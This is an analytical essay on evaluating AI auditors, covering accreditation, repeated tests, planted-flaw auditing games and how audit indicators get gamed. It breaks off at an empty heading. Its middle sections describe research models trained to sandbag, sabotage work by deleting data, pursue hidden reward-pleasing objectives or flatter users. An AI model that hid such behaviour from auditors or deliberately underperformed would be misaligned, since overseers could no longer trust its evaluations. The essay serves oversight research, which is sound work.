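ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, is the first international standard for organisations that certify AI management systems, which are the policies and processes companies use to manage their AI. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025) says the standard adds to existing requirements for certification bodies and is meant to ensure that they have the necessary competence and rigour. The final draft has sections on impartiality, conflicts of interest, staff competence and how auditors demonstrate their knowledge. BSI, Britain's standards body, describes the standard's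 purpose similarly in *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025). BSI also certifies companies' AI management systems, so it has a commercial interest in the standard.

A certificate of this kind means that a certifier has approved how the company manages its AI, but not necessarily that anyone has tried to make a particular model help with a cyberattack. Ghanem and Al-Bander add that the standard covers who controls the auditor, but not whether the auditor shares AI components with the system it audits or whether anyone could have altered the evidence.

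They find similar gaps in European and British rules. For high-risk systems, the EU's AI Act provides for either an internal check by the company or an assessment by a notified body, an outside organisation that a government has approved. The Act requires high-risk systems to keep automatic logs but does not require them to be tamper-evident. Amendments adopted in June 2026 postponed the obligations for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

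The British government's risk management toolkit for public-sector AI, published in September 2026, is mostly a form of self-assessment. Some of its measures call for testing by people "independent from the AI project team", but it does not specify how independent they must be. A colleague from another department who tested the system with the same underlying model could apparently qualify. The White House accord seems to set no qualifications for evaluators.

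### Whether accreditation predicts detection

Official approval does not guarantee honest reporting. The auditors in Gujarat and the testing stations in New York were all approved, and many still reported false or lenient results. New York's regulator even checked every station at least once in 2010, sometimes under cover, and revoked 66 licences. We can learn little from these cases about whether approval predicts competence, because there were no unapproved auditors to compare with the approved ones.

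In factory audits, auditors with more training in auditing found more violations, while those with higher educational credentials did not find significantly more, according to an account on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. This evidence is indirect, since neither training nor a degree is the same as accreditation, but it suggests that accreditation will be more informative if it requires training in the specific work. For an AI evaluator, that might mean practice in elicitation and in reading transcripts instead of a general degree in computer science.

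Accreditation can also be useful even if it doesn't predict which evaluators are best, because it can exclude clearly incompetent ones and give a regulator a credential to revoke. In principle, it would be easy to test how well accreditation indicates quality. Accredited and unaccredited evaluators could examine the same models with known flaws, and the accrediting body could publish how many flaws each group found.

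### Deep access without independence

A dependent evaluator may be more useful than an independent one if it has much better access. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that half of all serious flaws are detectable through the public interface, and that a skilled evaluator finds 80% of the flaws its access makes detectable. The table compares an independent evaluator that can use only the public interface with two equally skilled evaluators that have full access but depend on the developer.

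| Evaluator | Detection rate | Reporting rate | Audit quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, public interface only | 40% | 100% | 40% |
| Dependent, full access, strong right to publish | 80% | 90% | 72% |
| Dependent, full access, weak right to publish | 80% | 40% | 32% |

In this example, the dependent evaluator is better as long as it reports more than half of what it finds, which is not guaranteed. Gujarat's auditors could measure pollution inside the plants, but under the old rules they reported only about a third of the violations. The evaluator may also leave out the worst flaws, which an average reporting rate would not show.

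The dependent evaluator, despite its weak right to publish, might still make models safer, because it finds twice as many flaws as the independent evaluator and the developer can fix them privately. But the public cannot tell whether the developer fixed them, and a clean report from the dependent evaluator is less reassuring than one from the independent evaluator. A regulator that relies on published reports should therefore prefer the independent evaluator, though a developer that mainly wants to find its own mistakes might reasonably choose the dependent one.

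A contract that protects the evaluator's right to publish, like Apollo Research's with OpenAI, can narrow this gap. But the developer can still hire a different evaluator next time, as many drivers switch testing stations after failing an emissions test.

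## Repeated tests and planted flaws

Repeated tests and planted flaws both check the results of an evaluator's work, which accreditation does not. In a repeated test, several evaluators separately examine the same model and an organiser compares their answers to see how much a result depends on who produced it. In a planted-flaw test, the organiser puts a known flaw into a model and sees whether the evaluator finds it. This can show more than a repeated test, because the organiser knows the right answer and can calculate the evaluator's detection rate.

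### How laboratories compare their results

Laboratories that test food, water or blood have compared their results for decades, in exercises called interlaboratory comparisons. An organiser prepares a batch of material, checks that it is uniform and sends a portion to each laboratory. Each laboratory measures its portion separately and reports the result by a deadline. In an exercise described in *Proficiency of European GMO control laboratories to quantify MON89788 soybean*, official food laboratories received frozen samples of meat pâté and had six weeks to report how much of a genetically modified soybean the samples contained. The laboratories could use their routine method or improve it first. The organiser scored each result by its percentage difference from the assigned value, the figure treated as correct.

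Another common score is the z-score:

z = (x − X) / σ

Here x is the laboratory's result, X is the assigned value and σ (sigma) is the spread the organiser considers acceptable among competent laboratories. By convention, a z-score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory, one between 2 and 3 or between −3 and −2 is a warning, and one below −3 or above 3 means the laboratory should find out what went wrong. The international standard ISO/IEC 17043 sets requirements for the organisers of such tests, including their competence, their impartiality and how they check that the samples are uniform and stable.

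A z-score is only as reliable as the assigned value. An organiser who mixed the sample knows what that value should be. Otherwise, the organiser may have to use the participants' average, and a good z-score then shows only that a laboratory agrees with the others. AI evaluators usually have this problem because nobody can build a model with a known amount of hacking ability.

### Joint tests by government institutes

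The closest thing to an interlaboratory comparison in AI is a series of exercises by government institutes. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes the first, in which the US, UK and Singapore institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B on the same public benchmarks in October and November 2024. Two of these were GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems, and SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer. The table shows the scores each institute obtained, out of 100.

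| Institute | GSM8K, first result | GSM8K, after debugging | SQuAD2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9 | 96.2 | 77.5 |
| UK | 94.8 | 94.8 | 73.3 |
| US | 96.4 | 96.4 | 82.7 |

The difference in mathematics came from a technical fault. When the institutes shared their code and read the transcripts together, they found they had set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning and extracted its final answers differently. Someone who saw only Singapore's first result would have had no reason to suspect a fault. If an organiser had set an assigned value of 96 and a σ of 2, that result would have had a z-score of about −3, enough to require an investigation, and the corrected result would have had a z-score of 0.1.

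The difference on the reading test was larger, although no team had made a mistake. The US team spent extra time on its prompts and had the model reason step by step, while the other two gave it basic instructions. The US score was 9.4 points higher than the UK score, although each team had reported a margin of error of less than half a point. Those margins covered chance variation within each team's method, but not the effect of changing the method. The US score is the most useful of the three for a reader who wants to know what the model can do at its best.

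Three participants are also too few for z-scores to identify an outlier unless the organiser sets the assigned value and σ independently. If the organiser uses the participants' own average and standard deviation, no z-score can exceed 1.15, however extreme one result is. A score can reach 2 only if there are at least six participants. On the reading test, the three scores would have been −0.1, −1.0 and 1.0, so all three would have appeared satisfactory.

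*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports on the second exercise, which tested the safeguards of two models in ten languages. Singapore ran all the tests, and Japan and Australia repeated the Japanese and Mandarin ones on slightly different computing set-ups. The institutes also ran the English test three times and the Japanese test twice, and considered the runs consistent enough to analyse only one. The people marking the answers were less consistent, and occasionally changed their verdict when they saw the same prompt again. Two evaluators may therefore disagree partly because each one's own verdicts vary.

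The third exercise tested AI agents and was the network's largest. In one half, agents faced tasks involving fraud or private data, and both people and AI models judged whether the agents had behaved safely. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, found that the human and AI verdicts differed on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the language and the judging model. The AI judges were usually more lenient. For instance, some agents began a malicious task and then stopped to ask the user a question. The human markers failed them for partly complying, but some AI judges passed them because they had not finished the task. Two evaluators with identical transcripts could publish very different pass rates if one used human markers and the other an AI judge.

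Human markers also disagreed with one another, often because the task was ambiguous. For example, they could not agree on whether it is safe for an agent to send someone's personal data to a doctor without removing the name. Seah and colleagues recommend agreeing on what counts as a pass for such tasks before testing starts.

The other half of the exercise tested two agents on hacking tasks, with ten attempts at each task. On one benchmark of 79 tasks, one agent succeeded on some attempts and failed on others for 57% of the tasks, and the other agent did so for 49%. Evaluators who tried each task once could therefore get different results on many individual tasks by chance alone. The uncertainty in the overall success rate fell over the first five attempts at each task but fell little over the next five.

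Neither changing the prompt nor removing one of the agent's tools had a significant effect in the hacking tests, whereas better prompts had probably accounted for much of the gap on the reading test. Doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no extra successes. An evaluator can't easily predict which choices will matter for a new model, so it is worth varying several of them on a small set of tasks first. More randomness in the agents' answers made one agent perform worse. Seah and colleagues call that agent Model E in their detailed analysis and Model F in their closing summary, a kind of slip that a second reader can catch.

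The network, since renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, published its first best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, in 2026. Pairs of institutes have also worked together. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) describes an exercise with its Korean counterpart that tested whether agents leak sensitive data during common tasks.

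These exercises were meant to improve testing methods and did not rank the institutes. Private evaluators could learn something similar if a developer gave several of them the same question. In its September 2026 letter, the AI Evaluator Forum asks developers to use more than one evaluator and to let the evaluators publish how their conclusions differ. OpenAI's four embedded assessments mostly address different questions, so their reports will allow few direct comparisons.

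### Why agreement is not accuracy

If several evaluators disagree about the same version of a model, at least one of them is wrong or they are measuring different things. Agreement doesn't prove that they are right, because they may all be wrong for the same reason. In the third joint exercise, the agents ran into faults in the test environment, such as missing files, on 13% to 40% of the hacking tasks they failed. Seah and colleagues note that other routes to a solution remained, but the faults may still have lowered the scores. If they did, every institute that used the same environment would have found the same low scores, and their agreement could have been mistaken for evidence that the scores were accurate.

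A shared benchmark can have the same effect. Ten evaluators who used τ-bench with its original scoring would all have passed the agent that did nothing. If a model deliberately performs badly on the standard test, every evaluator who runs it will record a similar low score. Auditors can even agree because none of them did the work, as when many readings in Gujarat fell just below the legal limit.

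Evaluators can still estimate the detection rate from repeated tests if they compare individual flaws as well as overall scores. Ecologists use the same method to count fish. They mark and release one catch, then check what share of a second catch is marked. Suppose evaluator A finds 12 serious flaws in a model and evaluator B finds 10, including 8 that A also found. A's estimated detection rate is then 8 out of 10, or 80%. Its 12 flaws should therefore be about 80% of the total, which would be 15. Together A and B found 14, so probably about one remains.

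But this calculation assumes that the flaws B finds are no easier for A to find than the other flaws. If the model has ten more flaws that neither evaluator can reach with its access, the true total is 25 and A's detection rate is only 48%. These extra flaws can't be detected from the two lists. Evaluators with similar tools and training also tend to miss the same flaws, which makes their lists overlap more and their estimated detection rates too high. The method is therefore best for setting an upper limit on an evaluator's detection rate. If A found only 3 of B's 10 flaws, its detection rate is probably low, whatever other flaws the model has.

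### Auditing games

Planted flaws avoid this problem because someone knows in advance what there is to find. Researchers call a test with a planted flaw an auditing game. A red team trains a model to have a particular flaw, and a blue team investigates the model without knowing what the red team did.

The best-known early example is from Anthropic. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model with the hidden objective of doing whatever it predicted the scoring system used in training would reward, even when users would not want it. Four teams had up to three days to find out what was wrong with the model. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model messages as an ordinary customer can, failed.

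This fits the argument that evaluators can't find some flaws without deep access, but only one team had low access, so that team's skill could also explain the result. The game tested four teams on one flaw, which gives an idea of how hard that flaw was to find, but measuring an evaluator's detection rate would require testing one team on many flaws.

The UK's AI Security Institute helped run a harder game about sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately underperforms on a test. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team of three or four people prepared two sandbagging models and three benign ones. The red team had to prove that each sandbagging model could score at least 10 percentage points higher on some task. It could also give the benign models odd but harmless habits, to see if the blue team would mistake these for sandbagging.

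The blue team, also three or four people, had 160 person-hours to study the models, mostly by reading transcripts, varying prompts and examining the models' internal activity. In a second phase it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models further. Nobody told the team its results between the phases.

| Result | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbagging models identified | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
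| Benign models wrongly flagged | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Models classified correctly | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

Tossing a coin for each model would have given 2.5 correct answers on average. In the first phase, the blue team confidently chose one of the two sandbagging models as "the only model that should be deployed". In the second phase, it caught that model but stopped suspecting the other one. Lack of time was part of the problem. The team never trained the models further on some of the tasks, and later analysis suggests that doing so would probably have caught the second sandbagging model and cleared one of the benign ones.

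In the game, training on a single correct example was enough to restore the sandbagging models' full performance on a task, much as a little further training had done for the password-locked models described earlier. The training sometimes improved the benign models too, so improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. An evaluator who only needs to know how capable a model is can use this method without determining whether it was sandbagging. But the red team had trained these models to underperform, and Taylor and colleagues warn that full performance may be harder to restore in models that sandbag without having been deliberately trained to.

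In January 2026 Anthropic reported a much better result on easier flaws. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, but did not train them to hide it. They mixed these with two benign models. An automated agent held about 2,100 test conversations with each model, and Samuel Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, then reviewed the results. He classified all five models correctly within the two hours allowed. Coin tosses would do this about 3% of the time.

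The automated agent's reports and average scores identified only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had recorded clear sabotage by the other two, but it left the evidence out when it summarised thousands of conversations, many of which contained other strange behaviour. Bowman found the evidence by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores. An evaluator that had published only the agent's summary would have missed two dangerous models.

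Bowman got every answer right in two hours, while the blue team in the sandbagging game spent 240 person-hours and got most of its answers wrong. This does not show that Bowman is the better evaluator, because his saboteurs were not trying to hide, while the sandbagging models came from a red team that was trying to defeat the blue team. A published detection rate therefore means little unless the organiser also describes how hard the flaws were to find.

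### Testing automated auditors

Games with human teams are hard to repeat because there are few expert players, and they can't play the same game again once they know the answer. Automated auditors don't have this problem, because researchers can start the same AI agent afresh as often as they like. Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* applied such an agent to the 2025 game. A single agent found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts, and it often failed because it fixed on an early idea. When Anthropic ran many agents at once and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

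Anthropic built two other agents for the same project. One writes tests for a given behaviour, which distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it in 88% of runs. The other looks for any worrying behaviour. It found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, although a person had to read through its many suspicious transcripts. Anthropic had used the 2025 game to develop its investigating agent, so the 42% may overstate how well that agent would do on an unfamiliar model.

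*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a larger test released in February 2026, provides 56 models built from the same open model. Each has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as agreeing with users who are wrong, inventing citations or secretly favouring one country's interests. Every behaviour appears in four models, each trained differently, and none of the models readily reveals its behaviour. The newsletter *AI Safety at the Frontier* explains that the large number matters because success on a handful of models might reflect how those models were built rather than general skill at auditing.

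Sheshadri and colleagues then had an AI agent investigate each model 16 times with each of several sets of tools. The table shows how often the agent identified the planted behaviour.

| What the agent could use | Share of runs that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus the best tool, which uses a second model to generate varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Conversation, plus summaries from another automated audit | 30.9% |
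| Conversation, plus a tool that alters the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

Two of these additions made the agent perform worse. Agents that read the summaries from the other audit questioned the model roughly a third as often, and many followed up the suspicions in those summaries instead of looking for themselves. The honesty tool prompted models to confess to faults they did not have. Agents also neglected tools that could have helped, and in two thirds of the runs that offered one simple tool, the agent never used it. These results are direct evidence that more access does not always raise the detection rate, at least when the evaluator is an AI agent.

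These percentages would not transfer to a human evaluator. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and a stronger model would probably do better. The scoring was also generous, because the agent made ten guesses about the planted behaviour and a run counted as a success if any of them was right. An evaluator who sent a developer ten suspicions, nine of them mistaken, would not normally get full credit. Since every model in the collection has a planted behaviour, the test also cannot measure how often the agent would wrongly report a problem in a sound model.

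### How many planted flaws a test needs

A detection rate based on only a few planted flaws is imprecise. If an evaluator finds 16 of 20 flaws, its measured rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 94%. The table gives the interval for the same measured rate in tests of different sizes.

| Flaws found | Measured rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 5 | 80% | 28% to 99% |
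| 16 of 20 | 80% | 56% to 94% |
| 40 of 50 | 80% | 66% to 90% |
| 80 of 100 | 80% | 71% to 87% |

An evaluator that finds all 20 flaws could still have a true detection rate of only 86%. At that rate, it would have about a 5% chance of finding all 20 (0.86^20 ≈ 0.049).

Even so, planted flaws reveal differences between evaluators much faster than real failures do. In an earlier example, it took about 260 ordinary engagements to tell an evaluator that catches 90% of flaws from one that catches 70%, because only one model in ten was flawed. Suppose instead that each evaluator examines 20 models, all with planted flaws, and a regulator flags any evaluator that finds 15 or fewer. This rule would flag 76% of the worse evaluators and 4% of the better ones, which is about as accurate as the 260 engagements. If the regulator just compared the two evaluators' scores, the better one would score higher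 93% of the time, or 66% of the time with only five flaws each.

These figures assume that each flaw is a separate test of skill. Twenty models with variations of one flaw would provide much less information, since an evaluator that finds one will probably find the rest. The formula for correlated auditors also applies to flaws. If the 20 flaws come in four groups of five, and the results within each group have a correlation of 0.5, they provide only about as much information as 7 independent flaws. Similarly, AuditBench's 56 models share 14 behaviours, so they are a less varied test than 56 models with unrelated behaviours would be.

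The flaws should also differ in difficulty. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* argues that a proficiency test must separate the best performers from the worst, which it cannot do if nearly everyone gets the same items right or wrong. Using ordinary conversation, AuditBench's agent identified a model's strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but excessive deference to users in only 17 of 64. A test with only behaviours like the first would give almost every evaluator a high score.

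The test also needs sound models, and more than a few of them, so that the organiser can measure false alarms. An evaluator that clears all three sound models in a test could still have a false-alarm rate as high as 63%, and one that clears all 20 could have a rate as high as 14%. The sandbagging game had a single blue team, with five models in a practice round and five in the final round. Taylor and colleagues say that this was too few to estimate detection rates, so their result is better read as a warning that a competent team can fail badly.

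Investigating 20 flawed and 20 sound models would take a human team 1,280 person-hours at the pace of the sandbagging game's first phase, which was 32 person-hours per model. Several evaluators could share the cost of building the models, but each would have to investigate them itself. Automated auditors are much cheaper to test this way, and their results could help an organiser choose flaws of suitable difficulty for the human tests.

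### Whether the score applies to natural flaws

The main objection to planted flaws concerns what the score means:

1. A test with planted flaws measures how often an evaluator finds flaws that somebody put there.
2. Regulators and customers want to know how often it finds flaws that arise by accident in ordinary training.
3. Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, harder, or different in kind.
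4. A score on one sort of flaw need not apply to another.

The first two premises are hard to dispute. The third also has good support, though researchers disagree about the direction of the difference. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect their planted flaws are easier to detect than natural ones, because the brief extra training that plants a behaviour changes a small and recognisable part of the model, while a natural flaw may be more diffuse. Taylor and colleagues think theirs may be harder to detect than accidental ones, because a red team trained them in directly. A model that came to sandbag without such training might also reveal its plan in its written reasoning. A red team can plant only the flaws it thinks of, so these tests provide little evidence about flaws that nobody has imagined.

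AuditBench provides the best evidence for the fourth premise. Averaged over all tool sets, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest of the four model types and 22.2% on the hardest. Both types had the same 14 behaviours and differed only in their training. If changing how a behaviour is planted can more than halve the detection rate, the rate for natural flaws could well be different again.

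The ranking of tools in AuditBench changed with the type of model being tested. Tools that examine a model's internal activity raised the agent's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest type of model, but lowered it by almost 4 percentage points on the hardest. An evaluator that relied on those tools could rank high in one test and low in another. Where evaluators differ in general skill, such as careful reading of transcripts, their ranking could plausibly stay the same even if their success rates change. A team that finds more planted flaws than its competitors because of such skill would probably find more natural ones too.

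A second reply is that a bad score is still informative, because an evaluator that misses obvious planted flaws is unlikely to find subtle natural ones. This holds only if the planted flaws are at least as easy to find as natural ones, so an organiser who wants to exclude weak evaluators should choose easy flaws. The saboteurs in Treutlein and colleagues' game would be suitable. Passing such a test would show only that the evaluator had reached a minimum standard.

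To make the tests more realistic, organisers could also plant each flaw in several ways and publish the lowest detection rate beside the average. Another option is to use natural flaws that have already been discovered. If a developer discovers a serious flaw in an old model, it could give that version to an evaluator that has not heard about the discovery. However, because somebody has already found these flaws, they may be easier to find than those still hidden.

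The same approach could test audits of a developer's practices. An organiser might prepare a realistic set of policies and logs in which the developer claims to monitor all its internal models, but the logs omit one. The organiser could then easily score whether an evaluator notices the gap. A deliberately removed log probably also resembles a natural failure more closely than a behaviour trained into a model does.

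The direct way to answer the objection would be to give many evaluators both kinds of test and see whether those who find more planted flaws also find more natural ones. So far the only support is anecdotal. Anthropic's agent that found 7 of 10 planted behaviours also found unplanted ones in Claude 4, which Anthropic described when it released the model. The agent can therefore find some natural flaws, but nobody knows how many it missed.

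### Announced and blind tests

All of these games were announced, so the players knew they were being tested and had a reason to try harder than usual and to keep searching when they found nothing. AuditBench's agent was even told that every model had something to find. In ordinary work, most models may have no serious flaw, and an evaluator who finds nothing after a week may reasonably stop.

Medical and forensic laboratories have long experience with this problem. Accredited forensic laboratories must take regular proficiency tests, most of which are announced. According to *Blind testing in firearms*, the test samples differ from real cases in packaging, paperwork and how they reach the analyst. It also says researchers have found that analysts may behave differently when they know they are being tested. Critics also consider many of the tests too easy. In 2009 the US National Academy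 of Sciences recommended blind tests as a more precise measure of an analyst's accuracy.

Laboratories can improve their scores on announced tests in ways that don't improve their normal work. *A novel proficiency test to assess the animal diagnostic investigation process* describes two such ways. A laboratory may measure the test sample several times and report the average, although it would measure a routine sample only once. According to anecdotal reports, some laboratories also stop their other work and recalibrate their instruments for the test.

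Announced and blind results can differ greatly. In 1985 Hugh Hansen and colleagues at the US Centers for Disease Control reported a blind study of 13 laboratories that tested urine for drugs. On samples that contained cocaine, the laboratories' error rates ranged from 0% to 100%. They did better on samples that they knew were part of an evaluation, so the announced results had made their routine service look more reliable than it was. Drug testing has changed since then.

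Blind tests are possible even in complicated work. The Houston Forensic Science Center runs them in six departments, from toxicology and firearms to digital evidence, in addition to the announced tests that accreditation requires. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) explains that the centre first studied how evidence normally arrives in each department, so that test cases would look genuine. Its quality staff then create samples and submit them among the real ones. This tests the whole process, including how the laboratory receives and records evidence, as well as the analyst's skill.

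A blind test would be harder to arrange for an AI evaluator than for a forensic laboratory. A laboratory handles many cases, so one more attracts little attention, but an AI evaluator may have only ten engagements a year and knows each client well. The organiser would also need the developer's help, because only the developer can supply its model, and the developer could warn an evaluator it liked. An entirely fake engagement would also be very expensive, because it would take up months of the evaluator's time.

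Planting a small flaw in a real engagement would be more practical. An evaluator that examines several intermediate versions of a model could receive one extra version with a planted behaviour, or a set of logs with a few altered entries. The evaluator would agree in its contract that this might happen at any time. An outside organiser would keep a sealed record of what it had planted, and reveal it after the evaluator submitted its draft but before anyone published the report or acted on it. The evaluator could then remove the planted flaw from its findings, and the organiser could add the result to the evaluator's score.

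Each engagement would provide only a few such results, so measuring a detection rate precisely would still take years. Announced tests could supply the larger number of flaws needed to compare evaluators, and occasional blind tests would show whether evaluators work as carefully when they don't know they are being tested. If an evaluator found 18 of 20 flaws in announced tests but only 4 of 10 similar flaws in blind tests, the difference would probably not be due to chance, and the blind result would be the better guide to its ordinary work.

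## Which indicators would be gamed, and how

Gaming an indicator means improving it without improving the audit quality it stands for. A laboratory does this, for example, if it takes extra care only when it knows someone is testing it. AI evaluators have had little reason to do this so far, because hardly anyone compares them by numbers. That would change if developers chose evaluators by their scores or a regulator used those scores to accredit them.

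An indicator can also improve because the evaluator's work got better or because its clients' models got safer. If one model in ten has a serious flaw and an evaluator catches and reports 70% of these flaws, it will clear a flawed model in 3% of its engagements. The table shows three ways to cut that figure to 1%.

| What the evaluator did | Models with a serious flaw | Flaws caught and reported | Published failure rate |
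|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 70% | 3% |
| Improved its tests | 10% | 90% | 1% |
| Took safer clients | 3.3% | 70% | 1% |
| Claimed less in its reports, so that two thirds of its failures no longer counted | 10% | 70% | 1% |

Someone who saw only the last column could not tell these changes apart. A shift toward safer clients may be innocent, since cautious developers might prefer that evaluator. But if evaluators learn that risky clients hurt their record, they will turn those clients away, and the most dangerous models will go to evaluators with no reputation to protect. A regulator could prevent this by assigning models to evaluators at random, or account for it by comparing evaluators only on similar models. Someone would have to compare the scope of this year's reports with last year's to catch the narrower claims.

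### Why a target distorts the work

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once a government uses it to control something. People usually shorten this to "when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure." The psychologist Donald Campbell similarly argued in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976) that the more officials rely on a number to make decisions about social programmes, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the work it is meant to monitor.

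Suppose AI evaluators who spend more hours on similar models currently find more flaws, because they work longer only when they have something to investigate. If developers started to prefer evaluators with long hours, some evaluators would add hours without investigating anything. Longer hours would then no longer indicate that an evaluator had found more flaws, as Goodhart expected. Staff would also waste time they could have spent looking for flaws, which was Campbell's concern.

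The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, showed that a target can do harm even when nobody cheats. In their model, an employer pays a worker who divides effort between several tasks. The employer can measure the results of some tasks well, others badly and others not at all. Pay is a fixed sum plus a rate for each measured result:

pay = β + α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + …

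Here β is the fixed sum, each x is a measured result and each α is the rate paid for it. In the main version of the model, the worker's cost depends only on total effort, so a higher rate for one task always draws some effort away from the others. Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that an employer should reward a task less strongly when competing tasks are hard to measure. Sometimes the best contract is a fixed wage, even if one task has a good objective measure.

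Holmstrom and Milgrom's main example is paying teachers by their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drop curiosity, creative thinking and communication skills to concentrate on the basic skills in the exam. Holmstrom and Milgrom also mention a South Carolina teacher who gave students the answers to a statewide test in 1989 to improve the teacher's performance rating.

An AI evaluator faces a similar choice between running standard tests, which it can count and publish, and following up strange results, which is hard to measure. Suppose, as a made-up rule, that the percentage of flaws it finds is

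4√(hours on tests) + 4√(hours on follow-up)

so that each extra hour on either activity adds less than the hour before. The next table compares a flat fee with a fee that includes a bonus for every test.

| Fee | Hours on tests | Hours on follow-up | Total hours | Flaws found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 50 | 50 | 100 | 57% |
| Bonus for each test | 100 | 10 | 110 | 53% |

With the bonus, the evaluator works longer and runs twice as many tests, but finds fewer flaws. A reader who compared total hours and test counts would think the evaluator's work had improved.

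The flat fee does better here only because the evaluator does a sensible amount of follow-up without a reward. Holmstrom and Milgrom also assume that people will do some work without extra pay. That may be true of researchers who worry about AI risk, but a firm that only wants to finish quickly would take the flat fee and do very little. Rewards are also safer when the measure covers nearly the whole job, as it did for the pollution auditors in Gujarat, who were paid for accuracy.

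The model also implies that one worker should do the easily measured tasks and another should do the rest. A developer could pay one organisation for each standard test it runs, and pay a different one a fixed fee to explore the AI model. Paying per test would then take no time away from exploration.

### How auditors respond to inspections

Accounting firms' inspections of their own audits show that auditors shift effort towards what someone will check. As described earlier, audit teams work harder in the year of an inspection and return to their old level after a good rating. *The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort*, by Aobdia and Reining Petacchi, also finds that the inspections are often predictable and that teams concentrate their effort on the audits their firm goes on to select. *Audit Firm Internal Governance, Auditor Behavior, and Financial Reporting Quality*,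 an earlier version of the research by Aobdia, reports that partners can predict both when the firm will inspect them and which of their audits it will choose.

Some of this extra work seems to improve the clients' accounts, so the rating may be accurate for the inspected audit. But the firm uses the rating to judge the partner's work in general, and it is misleading about the audits that got no extra effort. Aobdia suggests that at firms with ineffective inspection programmes, the extra work was probably excessive documentation. Aobdia inferred this from the lack of improvement in clients' accounts and did not observe it directly.

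*The Impact of Account-Level Inspection Risk on Audit Program Planning Decisions* tested the cause more directly, in an experiment where 182 experienced auditors planned the hours for an audit. When told that inspectors were likely to look at trade receivables (money that customers owe the company), the auditors planned about seven more hours on them, although the risk of error had not changed. They moved hours away from accounts that were more likely to contain errors but less likely to be inspected. Holmstrom and Milgrom predicted this diversion of effort. The experiment measured planned hours, so it does not show how many errors auditors miss in practice as a result.

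Auditors also have a reason not to improve all their audits. *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* points out that correcting the problems inspectors find is likely to raise fees and lead to more adverse opinions on clients' internal controls. Either makes a client more likely to dismiss its auditor. A firm that improves only the audits it expects inspectors to choose can avoid most of that risk.

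### The stolen inspection lists and the exams

KPMG's US firm had a high rate of deficiencies in PCAOB inspections, and improving its results had become a priority. The SEC's *Six Accountants Charged with Using Leaked Confidential PCAOB Data* (2018) alleges that former PCAOB officials disclosed plans for inspections of KPMG's audits. According to the SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019), senior KPMG staff used confidential inspection lists to run a programme to review and revise working papers after the firm had issued its audit reports, and KPMG admitted the facts.

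Investors had already relied on the audit opinions, so the revisions could only make the audits look better to inspectors. Anyone who compared KPMG's deficiency rate with earlier years without knowing about the leak might have credited the firm with better auditing.

The same SEC order describes cheating on training exams. An earlier SEC order about failed audits had required some of this training. Staff who had passed sent images of their answers to colleagues, and partners in charge of audits exchanged answers with their subordinates. Others lowered the pass mark by changing a number in a web link, and sometimes passed with fewer than a quarter of their answers correct.

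Staff at other large audit firms cheated too. In 2022 the SEC fined Ernst & Young $100 million for cheating on ethics exams (Thomson Reuters, *US audit regulator imposes record penalty on KPMG Netherlands for exam cheating*). PCAOB (2024) fined KPMG's Dutch firm $25 million for widespread answer sharing over five years and for misinforming investigators. A year later, PCAOB (2025) fined the Dutch firms of Deloitte, PwC and EY a total of $8.5 million. It found that hundreds of people at each firm had shared answers or test questions between 2018 and 2022, including for tests on independence and professional integrity. The four Dutch firms neither admitted nor denied the findings.

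AI has made this kind of cheating easier. The Irish Times' *KPMG partner in Australia fined over using AI to pass AI test* (2026) reports that KPMG fined the partner A$10,000 for uploading materials from a training course on AI use to an AI tool. Semafor's *Accounting giant KPMG fines partner for using AI to cheat* (2026) reports that the firm had caught dozens of other staff using AI to cheat on exams.

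These cases prove that large firms' training records can be false, but not that the auditors who cheated did bad audits. In *Audit quality following regulatory enforcement against audit firms’ exam cheating scandals*, Guo examined what happened after regulators acted. The auditors involved became more likely to issue adverse opinions on clients' internal controls, and the clients that received those opinions later restated their accounts. The auditors also charged higher fees, which Guo attributes to extra effort. Punishing false records may therefore have improved the audits, perhaps because the firms expected regulators to watch them more closely.

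### Identical reports in technology assurance

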